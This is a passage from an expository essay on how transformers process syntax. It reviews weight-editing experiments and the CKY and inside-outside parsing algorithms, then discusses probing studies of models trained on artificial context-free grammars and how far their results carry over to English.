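The search adjusts its threshold until it has between two and five neurons, so the small number is less informative than the fact that the two singular words share a neuron. Yet suppressing such neurons mainly shifted the probabilities and had only a limited effect on which form the model preferred. Some of the patterns also reflected how often words occur together.

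The researchers also tested Rank-One Model Editing, which changes the MLP weights themselves. When they used it on grammatical patterns, the change affected only the targeted word and did not carry over to equivalent expressions, whereas a change to a rule of grammar should have an effect wherever the rule applies. They conclude that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", which often make linguistic sense but do not correspond to grammatical categories.

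Even an edit that works perfectly may not show where a model processes syntax. A researcher can make a model produce "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" by adding a vector that favours "is" in the last layer, even if that layer played no part in identifying the subject. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that tracing a fact's location and editing the fact can give conflicting results.

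*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) places an agreement "core" in one layer of each of six models. It chooses the layer where an intervention most effectively switches the verb between singular and plural. Number may be easiest to change there because earlier layers have already computed it, so this method may not find the layers that compute it.

An experiment in the web version of Goodfire's paper illustrates the problem with weights. The researchers chose a subcomponent that responds to the start of emoticons and changed the direction it writes, so that the model completed them as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, although five other subcomponents also responded to emoticons. But with 947 examples, a standard method that trains a small addition to the same matrix produced the surprised faces with fewer side effects than the edit, both near the emoticons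 and in other text. It also did not require anyone to know what the subcomponent did. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case.

An edit to the weights is better evidence of where syntax is located when researchers base it on their account of how the weights work and predict its effects in advance. Suppose they believe that one query-key pair identifies the subject. Removing that pair should make the model more likely to choose "are" after "The key to the cabinets" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", because the model would no longer identify which noun controls the verb. Removing other pairs of similar strength should not have this effect.

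## Testing the methods on models trained on a known grammar

If such a prediction about English failed, researchers would not know whether their method had missed the model's grammar or they had been looking for the wrong one. Linguists disagree about the syntax tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and nobody has a complete grammar of English to compare a model with. Researchers can instead write an artificial grammar, generate text from it, train a network on that text, and check whether their methods recover the right structure.

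Researchers who train a network on a known grammar still know only which grammar produced the text. Grammars R and L generate the same phrases, so a network trained on text from R could learn L without making a mistake.

### Filling a table of spans

Most of these experiments use context-free grammars, in which a rule replaces one symbol with others regardless of what surrounds it. In a probabilistic version, each rule also has a probability. In this small example, S is a sentence, V a verb and P a preposition:

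| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP V | 1 |
| NP → NP PP | 0.4 |
| NP → keys, cabinets or offices | 0.2 each |
| PP → P NP | 1 |
| P → to or in | 0.5 each |
| V → rust | 1 |

The CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, decides whether a grammar can generate a string. It fills a table with one cell for every span, or unbroken stretch of words, and works from single words up to the whole string. For each longer span, it tries every point at which the span could split in two. If a rule combines a symbol from the left part with one from the right part, the result goes into the cell. The table for "Keys to cabinets rust" looks like this (the numbers are for the next step):

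| | ends at "keys" | ends at "to" | ends at "cabinets" | ends at "rust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starts at "keys" | NP 0.2 | – | NP 0.008 | S 0.008 |
| starts at "to" | | P 0.5 | PP 0.1 | – |
| starts at "cabinets" | | | NP 0.2 | S 0.2 |
| starts at "rust" | | | | V 1 |

The top right cell covers the whole string and contains S, so the string is well formed. The cell for "cabinets rust" also contains S, because those two words would make a sentence on their own. But that S is not part of the parse of the whole string, since no rule allows a sentence after "to".

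The inside-outside algorithm uses probabilities to remove such false leads. Its first pass fills the same table with inside probabilities. For a symbol A and the words from *i* to *j*, the inside probability is

α(A, *i*, *j*) = Σ P(A → B C) α(B, *i*, *k*) α(C, *k*+1, *j*)

where the sum covers all rules for A and all split points *k*. For "keys to cabinets" this gives 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.008. The second pass works down from the whole string and computes outside probabilities, which measure how well a symbol fits the words around its span:

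β(A, *i*, *j*) = Σ P(B → C A) α(C, *k*, *i*−1) β(B, *k*, *j*) + Σ P(B → A C) α(C, *j*+1, *k*) β(B, *i*, *k*)

The first sum covers larger constituents in which the span is the right-hand part, and the second covers those in which it is the left-hand part. β is 1 for S over the whole string.

The probability that a span is a constituent of a given type is α times β, divided by the probability of the string. It is 1 for "keys to cabinets" and 0 for "cabinets rust". In the ambiguous sentence "Keys to cabinets in offices rust", "keys to cabinets" and "cabinets in offices" would each have a probability of one half. The outside probabilities can also be used to predict missing words. If "cabinets" is hidden, only a noun phrase fits the gap, so each of the three nouns has a probability of one third.

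### Weights that contain a grammar

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) prove that a transformer can run this algorithm by constructing the weights for one that does. For sentences of up to *L* words, their network has 2*L* − 1 layers. Roughly the first half computes the inside probabilities, one span length per layer, and the rest computes the outside probabilities. Each symbol of the grammar has its own attention head. To process "keys to cabinets", the NP head combines the information stored at "keys" with that stored at "cabinets", using a matrix containing the NP rule probabilities.

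In this network, the grammar is literally in the weights. Changing one entry of that matrix changes one rule for every sentence. Such a network would be a good test for methods that decompose weights, because researchers would know exactly what the decomposition should find. (It replaces softmax with a simpler function, so some methods might need adapting.)

The construction shows that a network's weights can implement parsing, but not that training produces such weights. It also requires a much larger network than BERT, which has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per word. A grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with trees, has about 1,600 symbols. To parse a sentence of average length, 25 words, with this grammar, the network needs about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per word.

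Zhao and colleagues therefore designed an approximate version that needs 15 heads because it keeps only the most frequent symbols and compresses their probabilities. They scored its trees by F1, which combines the share of proposed constituents that are correct with the share of correct constituents that the parser finds. On English sentences, the score fell from 78.8 with the full algorithm to 71.3, while a baseline that always branches to the right scores below 40. But the smaller network needs 51 layers for a 25-word sentence, so it does not show that BERT could parse in this way.

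They also prove that, on text from a probabilistic context-free grammar, no method can predict hidden words better than the inside-outside algorithm. A perfectly trained model would have to produce the same probabilities, though it could compute them by different steps.

### Constituents in trained models

To see what training produces, Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on text generated from the treebank grammar. The text has the structure of English sentences, but its words lack the usual connections in meaning. A linear probe on the activations of a 12-layer model recovered parse trees with an F1 of 71.3. The inside-outside algorithm, given the true grammar, scored 81.6, and probes on the initial word vectors scored below 41.

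Other probes predicted the algorithm's estimates of how likely each span is to be a constituent. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with these estimates for two-word spans, but only 0.51 for ten-word spans. A small neural network did better, at 0.93 and 0.77. The activations therefore contain something close to the algorithm's intermediate results, at least for short spans.

This does not show that the models follow the algorithm's steps. A model with only three layers predicted hidden words as well as the 12-layer one, and its trees scored 70.0. The constructed network would need 49 layers for a 25-word sentence, so the small model must be using a different method or carrying out only part of the algorithm.

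Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used much harder grammars. Their main ones have seven levels with three symbols on each level below the top, and each rule produces two or three symbols on the next level. The strings are typically a few hundred symbols long and highly ambiguous locally. On these strings, the researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, which usually completed new strings correctly. A linear probe then had to name the constituent that contains each symbol, at every level of the tree. For the hardest grammar, its accuracy was:

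| Level of the constituent | Standard GPT-2 architecture | Version with fixed attention | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Second | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Third | 94% | 96% | 45% |
| Fourth | 88% | 93% | 59% |
| Highest | 86% | 94% | 69% |

Most of this information is available at the last symbol of each constituent, and the models' attention fits that arrangement. After subtracting the average attention at each distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the end of one constituent attends especially to the ends of neighbouring ones. A parser that stores each constituent at its last word needs such links. For instance, to build "keys to cabinets" at "cabinets", it has to retrieve "keys". *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) points out that the attention heads with this pattern resemble those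 in the transformer it constructs, where heads combine the parts of a constituent layer by layer.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models largely imitate dynamic programming, the general technique of storing solutions to small problems and combining them, as CKY does. They consider it "nearly impossible" to identify which version a model uses, because the steps can occur in exponentially many orders.

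The version with fixed attention weakens their argument. Each of its heads averages over a set number of preceding symbols, regardless of what they are, so it cannot attend selectively to the ends of constituents. Yet constituents can be read from this version at least as well, and it learned the hard grammars better than the standard architecture did, though not as well as versions with more flexible attention. A model can therefore learn most of such a grammar without attending to boundaries. Ablating the boundary heads would show whether the models that have them depend on them.

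*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a transformer can handle nested brackets of limited depth even if the attention in one layer is nearly random, so a researcher who examined only that layer would find no sign of the grammar. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon and Krueger (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to models trained on brackets, arithmetic-like expressions and a small English grammar. Many of the features they found were interpretable, but some that tracked a property of the input had no causal effect on the model's computation.

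Allen-Zhu and Li's clearest finding about weights concerns word classes. In another experiment, each of the grammar's three lowest symbols stood for a set of words, much as "noun" stands for "keys" and "cabinets". The model's input vectors for the 300 words are weights, and after training they clustered by set. This locates the model's word classes but none of the rules that combine them.

### Calculating what each rule is worth

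A known grammar also lets researchers calculate how well a model could predict text if it knew only some of the rules. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses random grammars with three levels of rules and eight symbols on each level. The sentences have 8 to 27 symbols, and the model has to predict the last symbol.

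Suppose a model knows only which groups of two and three symbols the lowest rules can produce. It cannot tell whether the last three symbols form one constituent or belong to two. If each level has *v* symbols and the grammar allows a fraction *f* of the possible groups, the model's average loss should be about

ln(*vf*) + (1 − *f*) ln 2

With *v* = 8 and *f* = ¼, this is 1.21. A model that can recognise genuine groups of three should reach a loss of ln(*vf*), or 0.69, on the test sentences, in which every rule produces three symbols. A model that also uses the second and third levels of rules reaches a lower loss.

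During training, the loss fell in steps that matched the calculated values. At each step, a linear probe became able to read the hidden symbol that the improvement required. What a probe could read was tied to performance far more closely than in the English studies, where probe accuracy hardly predicted grammatical ability.

In models with 6 and 12 layers, the highest hidden symbol became readable around the middle layer, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction. Parley interprets the two halves of the model as the inside and outside passes. The order fits this interpretation, but a model that analysed the context in some other way before choosing a symbol would show a similar profile. The evidence comes from probes on activations, so it does not identify the weights that perform either pass.

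When every training sentence had the same tree shape, a three-layer model needed only one layer for each level of rules and had no separate second phase. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites a proof by Zhou and colleagues that the upward pass is enough in such cases, with the downward pass reduced to a single final layer. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) found that attention in successive layers followed the levels of a fixed tree. Parley's three-layer models never reached the best possible loss when the tree shapes varied. Transformers can therefore learn different procedures depending on how varied their training sentences are.

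### Three criteria stated in advance

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* says what should count as syntactic processing before it reports any results. A system must:

1. handle something that no device with a fixed amount of memory can handle, such as unlimited nesting;
2. respond systematically to inputs unlike those it was trained on;
3. develop internal states that correspond measurably to grammatical structure.

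The criteria do not require perfection, since people also fail on deeply nested sentences.

The system is a square grid with one cell for every pair of positions in an arithmetic expression, such as "id + id × id", where "id" stands for any number. All cells repeatedly apply the same learned rule, which depends on their immediate neighbours and on the two symbols at their positions. Training corrects only the output of the corner cell, which represents the whole expression and must classify it as valid or invalid, so the other cells are not directly trained to represent spans.

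The trained system classified expressions of up to 1,000 symbols without error, although it had seen none longer than 12. Its grid came to resemble a CKY table, with a correlation of 0.71 for the symbol that stands for a complete expression (0.60 on average over ten training runs). On two simple languages without nesting, the grid stayed almost uniform. The paper concludes that the system meets all three criteria.

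It is doubtful that the main system meets the first criterion, because it failed whenever brackets were nested two or more deep. A device with fixed memory can check expressions of any length if they have no brackets or only one level of them. A version trained on more nested examples is better evidence, since its training included nesting only up to depth four and it generalised to depth ten, though it was somewhat less accurate than the main system on long expressions.

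The third criterion sets no minimum correlation, so almost any positive value could satisfy it. On three other grammars, the correlation with the CKY table was only 0.22 to 0.25, with matched brackets and subject-verb agreement both at 0.22. The paper counts these as successes too.

Interventions show that the grid's arrangement matters. Shuffling the cells at every step reduced accuracy to 54 percent, where guessing gives 50. But freezing the half of the grid that corresponds to the CKY table left accuracy at 85 percent, which the paper suggests is about what simple shortcuts achieve. The model may therefore need that half only for the harder cases that shortcuts don't solve.

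The grid's values are activations, and the weights are the 18,658 numbers in the shared rule. The paper does not explain how these weights produce the pattern or what individual cells encode.

A transformer with about 166,000 parameters learned the same task and also generalised to 1,000 symbols. Like the grid, it failed on "((id))" until it had more nested training examples. The two systems behaved alike but moved information in very different ways. The transformer's attention concentrated on a few positions near the start of the expression and showed nothing like a table of spans. The comparison covered only attention, so the transformer's other activations might still contain a table.

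### From artificial grammars to English

English is harder to learn than these grammars in some ways and easier in others. Its vocabulary is much larger, and the English treebank grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li also tested has hundreds of times as many symbols as any single level of their hardest grammars. But English sentences are shorter and less ambiguous locally. An adverb followed by an adjective, for example, almost determines which phrase the two words belong to. Allen-Zhu and Li report that GPT-2-style models with only about 100,000 parameters can learn the treebank grammar. A model trained on English may therefore be able to rely on local clues where their hardest grammars would force it to parse.

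Natural text also gives clues to structure through meaning, such as the knowledge that people leave keys on tables. Artificial text lacks these clues, so a model trained on it has to rely on form. That makes the experiments clean, but it also rules out using meaning, which real models may rely on instead. Zhao and colleagues trained probes on their artificial text and tested them on real English sentences, using the same model. The F1 was 64.3, compared with 69.3 for probes trained on English. Most of the structure carried over to English, though the model had learned only from artificial text.

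A model that parses also doesn't have to use CKY or inside-outside. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every context-free language at every input length. The paper's solution repeats some layers more often for longer inputs and adds blank symbols as working space. For a string of length *N*, it needs on the order of *N*⁶ blank symbols in general, but *N*³ if the grammar is unambiguous. Ignoring constant factors, a 25-word string would need about 244 million blank symbols in general, or about 16,000 with an unambiguous grammar.

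Their algorithm for the general case divides a tree into parts of similar size and checks them in parallel, rather than building short spans before long ones. In the example above, one intermediate result could be that "keys to … rust" is a sentence with a noun phrase missing. CKY has no cell for this because the words are not next to each other. A researcher who compared a transformer running this algorithm with a CKY table would miss part of how the transformer parses.

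The limit applies to inputs of unlimited length, so it does not prevent an ordinary transformer from parsing the sentences people use. Because of the limit, though, a definition of syntax should not require an exact parser for sentences of unlimited length.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that results from artificial grammars carry over to English. They trained transformers first on artificial languages and then on ordinary text. With a suitable artificial language, a model with a billion parameters needed 33 percent less training text to reach the same loss as a model trained only on ordinary text, and it generalised better on linguistic tests. Attention heads that developed during the artificial stage remained crucial to the model's performance on tests of syntax. Models can therefore reuse heads learned from an artificial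 grammar to process natural language, but a model trained only on natural text might never develop the same heads.
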